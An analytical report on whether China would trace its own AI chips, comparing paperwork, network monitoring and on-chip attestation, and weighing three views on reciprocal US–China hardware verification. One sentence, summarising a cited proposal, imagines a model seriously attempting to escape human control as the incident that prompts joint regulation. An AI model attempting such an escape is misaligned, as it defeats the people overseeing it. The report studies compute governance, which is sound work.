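# China's interest in tracing and controlling its own AI chips

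## What tracing an AI chip means, and who in China would do it

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, now design and sell their own. Tracing a chip means keeping a reliable record of where it is and who holds it. Stronger forms of tracing also record what the chip is used for.

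Most of the public argument over tracing concerns American chips that end up in China in violation of American rules. China's government has its own reasons to keep track of Chinese chips. Factories can't make enough of them, officials want some of the technology to stay in China, and the security agencies distrust any hardware that a foreign power could read remotely. It is unclear whether these reasons justify building tracing features into the chips themselves. If they do, Beijing might also accept such features in a deal where other countries put matching ones in their chips.

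### The chips and who makes them

Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese line of AI chips. Cambricon is a specialist chip designer. The internet companies Alibaba and Baidu also design chips, Alibaba through its unit T-Head, which sells them under the name Zhenwu, and Baidu through Kunlunxin. According to the market research firm IDC, suppliers shipped 2.008 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 (Baptista and Pan, 2026, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Nvidia still led, though its shipments had fallen 44% in a year. IDC had put Nvidia's market share at 55% for the whole of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

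| Maker | Share of units, January–June 2026 | Units shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% (678,000) | about 2.2 million |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 28% (572,000) | about 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 265,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 116,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | 116,000 |

These figures are numbers of chips, so an Ascend counts the same as a faster Nvidia chip. IDC did not specify whether Nvidia's 34% included the B200 and B300, which Washington bars from China but smugglers have brought in anyway. The figures are therefore uncertain for smuggled chips, the ones for which tracing would matter. Such smuggling is a form of diversion, the movement of a chip to a user or place that its seller or government did not authorise.

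The problem looks much smaller for Huawei's biggest machines, which are harder to lose track of than smaller servers. Mint reported in September 2026 that the company had shipped more than 1,000 of its large AI systems, each containing hundreds of chips, to more than 370 customers. That is about three systems per customer, and Huawei presumably knows who all the customers are.

### One server, followed from the factory

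Suppose Huawei builds a server with eight Ascend accelerators and sells it to a cloud company in Hangzhou. A year later, the cloud company sells the server to a trader without telling anyone. China already has most of the paperwork and software that would apply to such sales.

The oldest way to trace the server is through administrative records. Huawei gives the machine a serial number and invoices the buyer, who enters it in an asset register. If the buyer borrows against it, the lender may file a description with regulators, and if it crosses a border, somebody fills in a customs declaration. Each entry comes from someone with a stake in the deal, who can lie or be vague. Huawei's ledger also goes out of date, still listing the server in Hangzhou after the resale.

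A case in Shanghai shows roughly how much an investigator can learn from documents. It involves Nvidia hardware, but a Chinese server would leave similar records. Bloomberg journalists found a serial number in the filings for a 96 million yuan loan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had made the machine, a rack holding 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. The journalists could not learn how it had reached Shanghai, and Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. Another company at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips but left out the serial numbers, which made the servers harder to trace. Kezhan had also received a shipment from Malaysia labelled "storage chassis" in customs records. The price was US$264,108 apiece, far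 too much for a chassis but about right for an AI server.

Platform monitoring uses the software that schedules and meters computing in a data centre. China is building a lot of it as part of a national computing network, a programme to link data centres across regions and owners so that users can draw on them as a shared resource. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set out the network's identifiers in its 2025 action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*. Each identifier describes a computing resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. Under a 2026 scheme for the network's regional and industry hubs, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a provider registers with its hub, receives a unique identifier and goes on file at the national hub. Monitoring software then collects operating data through gateways, and the hub reports the data upward.

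MIIT allocates these codes to pools of computing power, and the eight-accelerator server would be a small part of the pool the Hangzhou company registers. If the company removed the server, the pool would shrink by eight accelerators, which would look much like a breakdown from the national hub. The company could also overstate its pool or keep some machines off the network from the start. The plan covers "public" computing power, which providers offer to outside users, so it would not cover the server if a new owner ran it in a private machine room.

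A chip-level feature is a function in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) that proves identity, location or configuration, or that limits use. The basic one is attestation, in which a device makes a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or the software it runs. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes the starting point as a unique pair of keys built into the device, which the vendor vouches for with a certificate. In the usual procedure, the verifier (the party checking the evidence) sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs that number and a digital fingerprint of its firmware with its private key, which never leaves the hardware. The verifier then checks the signature against the public key and the certificate. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old response.

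Chinese industry has gone part of the way toward traceable chips. The Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC) drew up a standard for data-centre accelerators with Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head and others, and it took effect in May 2026. The *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025) requires every chip to have a unique identifier. It recommends, but does not require, an identity certificate generated from a protected module in the hardware, and it does not cover location or remote reporting. Huawei advertises remote attestation of its platforms, and Huawei (2025), the vendor's own account, describes a protected execution environment on Ascend chips that keeps users' data and models away from administrators. Researchers had already described a similar design for the older Ascend 910A in *Ascend-CC* (2024), and reported that it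 needed no changes to the AI software.

Forging an attestation requires the vendor's signing keys or a key extracted from inside a chip. CSAC takes this threat seriously enough to recommend protection against people who try to infer keys from a chip's timing, power draw or electromagnetic emissions. After a resale, though, the trader's customer could still get a valid signature from any of the eight accelerators, since the chip holds no information about who owns it. Attestation proves only which chip is responding. To learn that the chip has changed hands, an official would also need a register that links it to its lawful owner, and the new owner would need a reason to connect it. Location verification would add a rough check on place, for example from the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server. An owner can defeat this too by keeping the server containing the chip offline, unless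 the chip stops working when it goes too long without a check.

So the paper record and the chip-level feature support each other. The accuracy of a serial number in a loan filing depends on the clerk who typed it. If the borrower also had to produce a signature from the chip, it would be much harder to invent a server or list one that was no longer there.

A remote check can also be used as a weapon. A backdoor is a hidden or undeclared function that lets an outsider read from, locate or disable a device, and it can be technically very similar to a tracing feature. The two differ in whether the owner knows about the function and who can trigger it.

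### Three questions that people tend to merge

Beijing plainly wants to know where some accelerators are and who uses them, at least for some purposes. Companies need approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington still allows (Baptista and Pan), so officials get a list of would-be buyers. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* reports that in August 2025 MIIT wanted Alibaba and ByteDance to explain why they had bought Nvidia's H20 chips instead of Chinese ones.

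It is unclear whether Beijing wants that information from the chip itself, since MIIT put its question to the companies. The government can summon a firm's executives, license its imports and audit its data centres, so it may find a signed message from the chip convenient but unnecessary. The case for chip-level features therefore depends on situations where those methods fail, such as a resale that both parties hide.

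Even if Beijing wanted to trace its chips, and to build the tracing into the chips themselves, it could still refuse to let a foreign verifier see the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the US Commerce Department concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of American export controls, and warned that using them would also be a violation. Beijing therefore has reason to worry that the US could use a list of Ascend owners to choose targets for sanctions.

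A reciprocal feature is meant to get around this problem. It is a tracing or limiting function that two rival states both accept on their own chips, with results each can check. For example, Washington and Beijing might agree that every accelerator above a certain performance, including Nvidia's and Huawei's, must send a signed statement of its identity and rough location once a month, and that each government can check the other's statements. An American rule that made only Nvidia's chips in China report to an American server would not be reciprocal, and neither would a feature on Huawei's Ascend chips that reported only to Beijing.

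Engineering proposals for this come mostly from Western researchers. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a "Guarantee Processor" with direct access to the data moving in and out of an accelerator. They have international security needs in mind and think it could support anything from basic usage auditing to automated verification. Theirs is a design study, and even a technically sound design may not give either government a reason to sign an agreement.

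A government could also accept a foreign verifier but reject chip-level features. For example, two governments could let inspectors visit each other's data centres and count machines.

### Which part of Beijing

"Beijing" is shorthand for at least seven bodies with a possible interest in tracing, and they don't want the same thing.

MIIT, which regulates industry and telecoms, has done the most. It wrote the identifier plan, and its local telecoms offices are to run the identifier and monitoring systems at the regional hubs. Its stated motive is efficiency. In an explainer from its telecoms bureau, *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025), the ministry describes the goal as making computing power as easy to use as water and electricity. For that, officials need to know how much capacity a pool has and whether it is available, but they have little use for the history of a single accelerator.

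The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, directs major investment. It is drafting a plan for a data-centre network that would cost about 2 trillion yuan over five years and get at least 80% of its technology from domestic suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* (2026). The National Data Administration, set up under the commission in 2023, handles data policy and shares the work on the national computing network. An 80% rule would require some checking of what operators actually install, but purchase records and occasional inspections would probably be enough.

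The Ministry of Commerce runs the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In October 2026 it proposed adding AI chip designs and computing clusters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a spokesperson gave the aim as "the safety and controllability" of the technology. While the draft is pending, exporters must register covered deals in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this as an effort to collect better data before deciding what to license. The customs service checks physical goods against their declarations, so it has to deal with the "storage chassis" problem. If any part of the government wants chips that can prove their location, these two are the most likely to.

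The Cyberspace Administration regulates data and network security. It shares its staff and offices with the Communist Party's cyberspace office, according to a translator's note to MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). The party office co-signed that plan, which includes two goals that could come into conflict: unified identification and authentication of computing resources, and "secure and trustworthy" hardware under China's own control.

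The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage, so it has the strongest reason to suspect any chip that can send out messages. It is probably also involved in approving chips. In May 2026 two official centres certified nine Chinese AI chips for government buyers, including Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910 and two T-Head models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* (2026). Analysts outside China have long described one of these centres, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre, as an arm of the ministry.

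A location feature in Ascend chips would therefore get a mixed reception. Commerce officials could use it to spot a server that had gone abroad without permission. Counter-intelligence officers would ask who else might learn to trigger it, and MIIT could run its network without it. No agency is clearly in charge of the matter either. Neither MIIT's 2025 plan nor the 2026 hub scheme makes any agency responsible for a register of individual accelerators, so there is currently no national list of the unique identifiers that CSAC now requires in every chip.

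## Three views of what Beijing's interests imply

An optimist about tracing would say that a national list of Chinese AI chips is the obvious next step. A sceptic would say that Beijing has done without one because officials can already find out what they want to know by asking. A counter-intelligence officer might say that a complete list of Ascend chips, each able to respond to a remote check, would greatly help any foreign intelligence service that obtained it.

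The three views have no established names, so this report calls them the stepping-stone view, the paperwork view and the refusal view. Because most of the literature is about American chips or a future treaty, each argument needs some adapting before it applies to Beijing and Huawei.

### The stepping-stone view

On this view China will build tracing for its own reasons, and a later deal with the United States could make use of it. The argument runs like this:

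1. Beijing is short of AI chips, wants to keep some of the technology at home and worries about who can interfere with its computing. All of this gives it reason to know where its chips are and who uses them.
2. Paper records and platform monitoring miss some of what it wants to know, such as a resale that both parties hide. A chip that can prove its identity and rough location would catch some of those cases.
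3. So Beijing has reason to put tracing features in Chinese chips even if no other country does the same.
4. Once the chips have such features, opening them to a foreign verifier costs much less than starting from nothing.
5. Beijing would get something worth having in return, namely the same information about American chips.
6. So Beijing could accept reciprocal features, and its domestic interests make that more likely.

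*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view. The Oxford-led study examines how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. It lists policies that a country can start alone or with a few partners and that can later grow into wider cooperation. One is to keep better track of AI chips and the equipment used to make them. But that tracking could be done on paper, and the policy is meant for states in general. The study does mention Huawei, saying that new chip features might require the company's active participation.

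*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how commercial security features could become a means of international regulation. Companies first buy security to protect their models from theft, and American export rules give them another reason to do so. The early systems may be crude, relying largely on locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras. Governments then require the equipment in certain data centres. Later, an AI-related incident, such as a serious attempt by a model to escape human control, convinces the major governments that they must regulate together. They turn to the systems already in place because they have nothing better, then exchange design documents and take sample components apart to check them.

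American policy drives the early stages of that story. A version about Beijing would have to replace American export controls with Chinese shortages and Chinese export rules. That substitution is fairly plausible, since Huawei already advertises attestation, and Petrie and colleagues think even weaker versions of their technology could help with domestic regulation, though they don't say which country's.

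*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes that states find the stockpiles of AI chips inside their own borders, and says they could require new chips to prove their location in order to run. The proposal would suit Beijing as well as Washington. The location check would have to be always on, because an owner could otherwise disable it before moving the chip. A chip that only reported information about itself would help Beijing keep records, but a chip that stops running when it fails the check has an off switch that someone must control.

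*Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, recommends tracking individual chips rather than data centres. Many data centres don't train AI, and the chip supply chain is easier to secure because it has so few producers. China's national computing network instead gives identifiers to pools of computing power. If MIRI is right, the network would be a poor basis for a treaty, although it might still suit the ministry that runs it.

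The claim that existing features are easy to share is plausible and has some support, but it may be the weakest step in the argument. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, includes an estimate that adequate hardware security would take leading chip firms between 18 months and four years. A government whose firms had already done this work could sign a deal sooner.

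Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that adapting existing designs would work, though it might seem cheaper and faster. They write that chip companies hurry their products out and plan for weaker attackers than a government, and that the security functions are often hard to separate from the rest of the manufacturer's proprietary system.

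The attacker also changes under a treaty. When Beijing traces chips at home, the suspect is someone like the trader who bought the Hangzhou server, and Huawei and its signing keys are on the government's side. Under a treaty, the suspect is Beijing, which could pressure Huawei to sign anything. A feature that catches such traders every time could therefore still give Washington no evidence of whether Beijing is complying.

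Beijing would also have to want the deal. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to ask when a comprehensive agreement on AI would hold. Assuming the parties detect cheating fast enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or below, the agreement is stable if they see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination and think winning is less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

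A rough calculation shows why the numbers fall about there. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 and, for simplicity, that losing the race and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as the agreement. Tracing could lower one of these factors by exposing cheats sooner, but it would not change the other two, which depend on how dangerous Chinese leaders think AI is and how much they want to win.

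### The paperwork view

Defenders of the paperwork view agree that Beijing wants to know where its chips are, but they doubt that the chips themselves can provide much additional information.

1. Beijing mostly wants to know who holds its chips, how many they have, where the machines are and whether they are busy.
2. The people who know this are few, and Beijing can make them tell. A handful of companies design the chips, the state owns or licenses many of the large operators, and exporters need official permission for sensitive deals.
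3. So sales records, licences, platform software and occasional inspections give Beijing most of what it wants at low cost.
4. Chip-level features would add little, because a chip doesn't know who owns it and an owner can unplug it.
5. They would also cost money and engineering time, and a fault could put scarce chips out of action.
6. So Beijing has little reason to build them, and a treaty would find little Chinese tracing hardware to borrow.

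Much of the support comes from people who favor chip-level features. The full report behind MIRI's summary, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rates how feasible each tool is and estimates how long it would take. It rates the feasibility of a register of chip owners and locations as "high" and estimates that it would take less than a year. Owners would report their chips to a central regulator, and every sale would require an update.

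Hardware features don't remove the need for that register either. CNAS wants them alongside some way of tracking who owns data-centre chips, plus inspections where necessary. Aarne and Petrie argue that inspectors looking for tampering have to know whom to visit, that a government can't punish a violation without knowing who controls the device, and that older chips without the new features would need watching too. In their view, a system could do without the register only if its tamper-proofing were perfect, its chips could reliably block every violation, and nobody worried about chips outside the system. Beijing would therefore probably need the register in any case, and the open question is how much a chip-level feature would add to it.

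*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, and four include verification on the chip. This suggests that people think of registers first, but it doesn't show that registers work better.

They also cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which used publicly available information to trace chips to their owners and had no power to make anyone answer questions. Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It did worse on China, where it could attribute 1.12 million chips to the country but not to particular companies. A Chinese ministry can get information directly from Huawei, so it should be able to trace chips in China considerably better.

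Beijing's position is very different from Washington's. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for ways to check a chip's location, user and use that the US could introduce in about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, is short of resources, so they favour methods in which private companies do much of the work. The chips that worry the bureau are also largely in other countries, where its officials have no police powers. Most Ascend chips, by contrast, are presumably in China, and a Chinese official who doubts a data centre's figures can send someone to count the chips.

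Beijing's recent rules fit this picture. The Ministry of Commerce first responded to a new worry about AI leaving the country with a registration form for deals, part of its draft export controls. According to ChinaTalk, the form asks for the recipient, the user, the end use and the level of secrecy. Chinese companies that build and operate computing centres abroad would get automatic licences once they had registered, a ministry spokesperson said, according to the state-run Global Times. These rules cover technology rather than individual servers, so they are only indirect evidence.

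Chip security features are also unusually costly when chips are scarce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of ways to check large-scale AI development, warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. China has too few accelerators to scrap working ones. Features that can stop a chip add another risk. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop running unless it installs a firmware update about every three months. If the update system failed, healthy chips would sit idle in a country that can't make enough of them.

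Paperwork works best when there are few owners. *The Closing Window* proposes that governments could limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them to cloud services, so that the hardware stays with a few large operators. That proposal could even support this side of the argument, because it would leave fewer owners to ask and fewer of the small resales that paperwork handles badly.

The view looks weaker for chips abroad. An inspector from Beijing can't walk into a data centre in Malaysia, and the local operator may have no reason to answer a Chinese official's letter. If Beijing cares a lot about Ascend servers outside China, its position is similar to that of the United States, where experts have repeatedly turned to hardware-based controls.

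Records that satisfy Beijing may not satisfy anyone else. Aarne and Petrie point out that governments may be able to make companies under their control falsify records. Proving that a country has no secret data centre would also be very hard. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly notes that rules in the EU, the US and China rely partly on developers' own reports, and that these can't replace outside oversight.

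But a holder of the paperwork view need not give up on a deal. Two governments could compare registers and send inspectors. There is a precedent for this in China. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail there, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out treaty-based inspections in the country's civil nuclear sector and works there with Chinese state bodies. This might be enough for some agreements. Aarne and Petrie think that tracking the semiconductor supply chain would be sufficient to support a cap on a country's total data-centre computing power, without special hardware in the chips.

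### The refusal view

The refusal view takes the same desire for control and draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the one in the stepping-stone view.

1. Beijing wants control of its computing because it sees foreign influence over key technology as a threat to national security.
2. A feature that reveals where a chip is, or stops it from working, is useful to anyone who obtains the keys or finds a flaw.
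3. Nobody can examine a finished advanced chip and prove that its features do only what the designer claims.
4. Matching features on American chips wouldn't make up for this, because Washington could do more harm with the information than Beijing could.
5. So the more Beijing cares about control, the less willing it will be to accept any feature that an outsider could read or trigger.

The moderate form of the argument rules out features that a foreign verifier could use. The strict form also rules out features meant only for Beijing, because a foreign intelligence service might gain access to those too.

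Even supporters of verification concede much of this. Harack and colleagues write that it may be "extremely difficult" to prove that new on-chip mechanisms have no covert purpose. Chip companies guard their designs closely, and techniques that could reveal a finished chip's full structure would destroy it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that on-chip verification faces severe and unsolved security problems.

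Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, and they expect that sufficiently suspicious states may accept only a design made from scratch. Some proposals require a chip to renew an operating licence periodically. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed that mechanism for the other's chips, it could plant flaws and use them to restrict the chips, which is presumably the first danger a Chinese security official would raise.

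These proposals are also harder for Beijing to accept because they come from American research that treats China mainly as a place the chips must not reach. CNAS's report cites exports to China as an example of the more hostile environments in which the features would have to work. Its plan for getting the features into all the most advanced chips relies on a few allied countries that control the supply chain. Later that year, CNAS (2024) argued that hardware features could help detect and deter smuggling of AI chips into China.

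CNAS says that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors. A counter-intelligence officer could accept this and still object, because an operating licence could let a regulator in Washington stop a chip by declining to renew it, even if everyone knew about the arrangement beforehand.

The claim that matching features can't remove the imbalance between the two sides depends partly on what each could do with the results. Washington could use a list of Ascend owners to pick targets for sanctions. Beijing has less use for a list of Nvidia chips in Texas because it has little authority over most of their owners.

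Chinese officials' general statements fit the opening premise well. ChinaTalk quotes Xi Jinping telling a study session in 2020 that "Intellectual property protection weighs on national security". The government's calls for trustworthy hardware and controllable AI technology also fit the premise.

None of these statements is about chips that report their location, so it is an inference that controlling its own technology requires China to refuse readable chips. The Ministry of Commerce spokesperson also said in Global Times that China's oversight would help advance international AI governance, which does not suggest refusal. Chinese commentators quoted in Asia Times are wary of American chips for a different reason. One of them welcomes "reasonable use" of foreign technology but warns of lock-in, meaning that China could come to depend on an American supplier, and that concern implies no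 position on tracing.

The strict form of the view is also hard to reconcile with the fact that Huawei advertises remote attestation and the industry standard recommends identity certificates. The moderate form is therefore easier to defend, since it holds that Beijing can accept such features as long as the keys stay under Chinese control.

Even the moderate form leaves room for a deal. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. One option in his study with Trager and colleagues is to leave the AI chip alone and put checking devices elsewhere, such as in a data centre's network equipment. The two sides could design these devices for a narrow purpose, make them together in an older type of factory, and perhaps have them ready within months. Someone who refuses chip-level features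 because nobody can inspect them might accept a simpler device that both sides had helped to build.

### Where the three part ways

All three views assume that Beijing wants to control its AI chips. They disagree about what the chip itself can add to paper records, and about what happens when another party examines the results.

| Claim | Stepping-stone view | Paperwork view | Refusal view |
|---|---|---|---|
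| Beijing wants to know where its chips are | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips can tell it things that records can't | Yes | Very little | Perhaps |
| Beijing could keep a tracing feature to itself | Yes | Beside the point | Doubtful |
| A feature built for Beijing would be cheap to share | Yes | There would be none to share | No |
| Matching features on American chips would make sharing acceptable | Yes | Possibly, though inspectors might do | No |

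People who hold the paperwork view reject an early step in the stepping-stone argument, the claim that chips would catch what records miss. People who hold the moderate refusal view can accept that claim and even agree that China should build tracing for itself, but they reject the later claim that Beijing could then easily open the system to foreigners. A stepping-stone supporter would reply to the paperwork side that a chip that stops working without regular checks does catch a hidden server, and to the refusal side that two governments with the same exposure have the same reason to behave.

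The paperwork and refusal views both predict that Chinese chips won't report to Washington, but new facts would affect the two views differently. If Huawei found a way to add location checks at almost no cost, the main objection in the paperwork view would weaken, but the main objection in the refusal view would not. If China ordered every Ascend chip to prove its location to a ministry in Beijing, that would be strong evidence against the paperwork view and would rule out the strict form of the refusal view, but it wouldn't count against the moderate form. It would also be far from proof of the stepping-stone view, because Beijing may never want more than a system that reports only to Beijing.

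The stepping-stone view is the hardest to support because it needs all four of the disputed claims in the table to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be only about a 24% chance that all four were true. The 70% is made up, and the claims aren't really independent, but a view that depends on several uncertain claims is still less likely to be true than any one of them.

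A reciprocal deal doesn't depend on that chain, however. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification systems, argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that such technology would let both countries slow AI development without having to trust each other. The firm has an obvious interest in saying so, and the paper doesn't discuss Ascend chips. But its argument doesn't require China to have traced its own chips first. A bad enough scare about AI could lead the two governments to build a system from scratch.

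### The points in dispute

Which view fits Beijing best depends largely on five questions of fact:

1. Whether sharing out scarce computing power requires knowledge of individual chips. If officials can do it with totals for each pool, the shortage gives them little reason to trace chips one by one, and the paperwork view gains.
2. Whether Beijing wants to control where Ascend chips go after their sale, above all outside China. This is where records are weakest and a location feature would be most useful.
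3. Whether China's security reviews treat a tracing feature as a protection or as a hole. Reviewers might welcome a chip that can prove its identity and reject one that answers a stranger.
4. How China traces other goods that it cares about, such as drones, rare earths and batteries. If it usually puts the tracing in the product, that helps the stepping-stone view, and if it relies on licences and ledgers, that helps the paperwork view.
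5. Whether a feature built for Beijing could ever convince a foreign verifier, given that Beijing has power over the companies that hold the signing keys.

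## Does allocating scarce computing power require tracing individual chips?

Beijing has several reasons to keep track of its AI chips, and the shortage is the easiest to document. Ascend cards, the boards that carry the processor and its memory, are scarce, so when one sits idle, some other company would like to have it. But officials could know that 3,000 cards are idle without knowing which 3,000, and the case for tracing individual chips depends on whether they need to know which.

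### How short the supply is

In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the Ascend 950DT, its most advanced AI card, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). That was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, depending on the contract. The 950PR, a cheaper card in the same series, had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. The older 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000. The figures come from unnamed people in the trade, and Huawei did not comment.

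Memory accounts for much of the rise. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply them with data quickly, and South Korean and American firms dominate the advanced end of that market. Washington tightened its controls on sales to China in December 2024. Chinese chipmakers have since relied more on the grey market, where memory typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to The Standard's sources. Tracing finished cards could help China get more out of the cards it has, but it would not increase the supply of memory or lower its price.

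Companies also report a shortage, consistent with the price lists. An executive at Moore Threads, another Chinese chip designer, told Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场*, that demand exceeds supply and compared the chips to cement during a railway boom. Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, only 3% more than the year before and less than it had planned. Its president blamed the supply of AI chips, according to Yang's interview with the Tencent executive Tang Daosheng (2026). He said Tencent had wanted to buy cards but couldn't get them for a long time.

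Chinese companies have also been able to rent American chips in other countries, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. It covers suppliers who know that their chips will go to a data centre serving companies headquartered in China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the supplier needs a licence if those companies get access to more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). Data centres already above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

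A chip's TPP is the number of calculations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, which matches the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

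By the same calculation, the American threshold equals roughly 1,500 of Huawei's Ascend 950 cards. According to Yang, Huawei's new Ascend 950 "supernode" links 1,024 processors and reaches 1 EFLOPS, or a billion billion calculations per second, on 8-bit numbers (FP8). That is about 1 PFLOPS, or 1,000 trillion calculations per second, for each processor, which gives a TPP of about 8,000.

The limit of 750 H100s is low for a large Chinese AI company. A company can't easily get around it by spreading its work over several sites, because data centres that share workloads count as one. The rule also covers firms that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It exempts commercial recommender systems, and its effect depends on how many licences the US government grants. But it will presumably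 send some demand back to China, where customers will be waiting for the same Ascend cards.

The American rule relies on customer records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the rule, previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If a data centre won't supply this information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a red flag and resolve it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip that could prove its location would be of little use here, because the chip may be in Malaysia lawfully and BIS wants to know who has logged in to use it.

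### Who does the allocating

Allocating scarce computing power means deciding who gets new cards and then whose work runs on the cards already installed.

Chipmakers handle most of the sales. One of them, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors and gave up some it had set aside for its own use, according to one of The Standard's sources. It needed an order book to do this, but not a tracking signal. If Beijing wanted to overrule such decisions, it could start with the same order books and would need to contact only a few companies.

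Installed cards are harder to allocate, because demand changes by the hour and spare capacity may be a thousand kilometres from the people who want it. Tencent's Tang described matching different kinds of work to computing power as a very complex optimisation problem. The national computing network is supposed to solve this problem.

There is some disagreement about how far the state should go. Fang Lei, an executive at a firm that sells computing power, told China Securities Journal that users should decide how to combine capacity from different suppliers, since they care most about the cost. He described the state's network as the foundation for such a market. If he is right, officials need good information about prices and availability but can leave customers to notice when a supplier delivers less than it promised.

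### What the national network keeps track of

MIIT issued the interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, in May 2025. It set a 2026 target for a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules, and for platforms connecting the public computing resources of the country's leading providers. By 2028, nearly all public computing power in China is supposed to be connected in a standard way. *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity* (Liang and Cui, 2025), an English summary, describes the 2028 goal as "full-scale" interconnection, but the Chinese text uses the softer "basically achieve".

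The ministry's telecoms bureau says the plan responds to low utilisation, poor coordination between regions and between types of chip, and a mismatch between supply and demand. It does not list theft, smuggling or resale among the problems.

The national platform is responsible for issuing identifiers, monitoring operation and publishing market information. It is not entirely clear what the identifiers attach to. The plan calls for a single coding system that covers ordinary computing, AI computing and supercomputing, as well as virtual machines, containers (packaged programs that can run on any suitable computer) and programming interfaces. Some identifiers will therefore refer to services that may run on different hardware from one day to the next. The plan's provisions on allocating codes mention only pools of computing power.

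The system can be more precise than that, with an identifier that leads from a city to an availability zone (a separately run part of a cloud provider's capacity), then to a server and finally to a chip. It combines internet addresses, software identifiers and hardware addresses into a "computing path". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信通院), a research institute under MIIT, led the design work and describes it in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026). CAICT wrote in January 2026 that the technology was in early use in pilots in some regions and industries.

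So the network could, in principle, point to a single Ascend processor, but the address identifies the processor's location rather than the particular chip. A scheduler uses the path to find somewhere to send work. If a technician replaces the card in the fifth slot of a server, the scheduler can keep sending work to that slot, and where the old card went doesn't affect scheduling.

Later versions may be harder to fool. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *面向算力互联网的算力标识符体系设计*, propose an identifier system with continuous validation and identity authentication. But a provider's software could authenticate with a key that the platform has issued to the company, without involving the chips.

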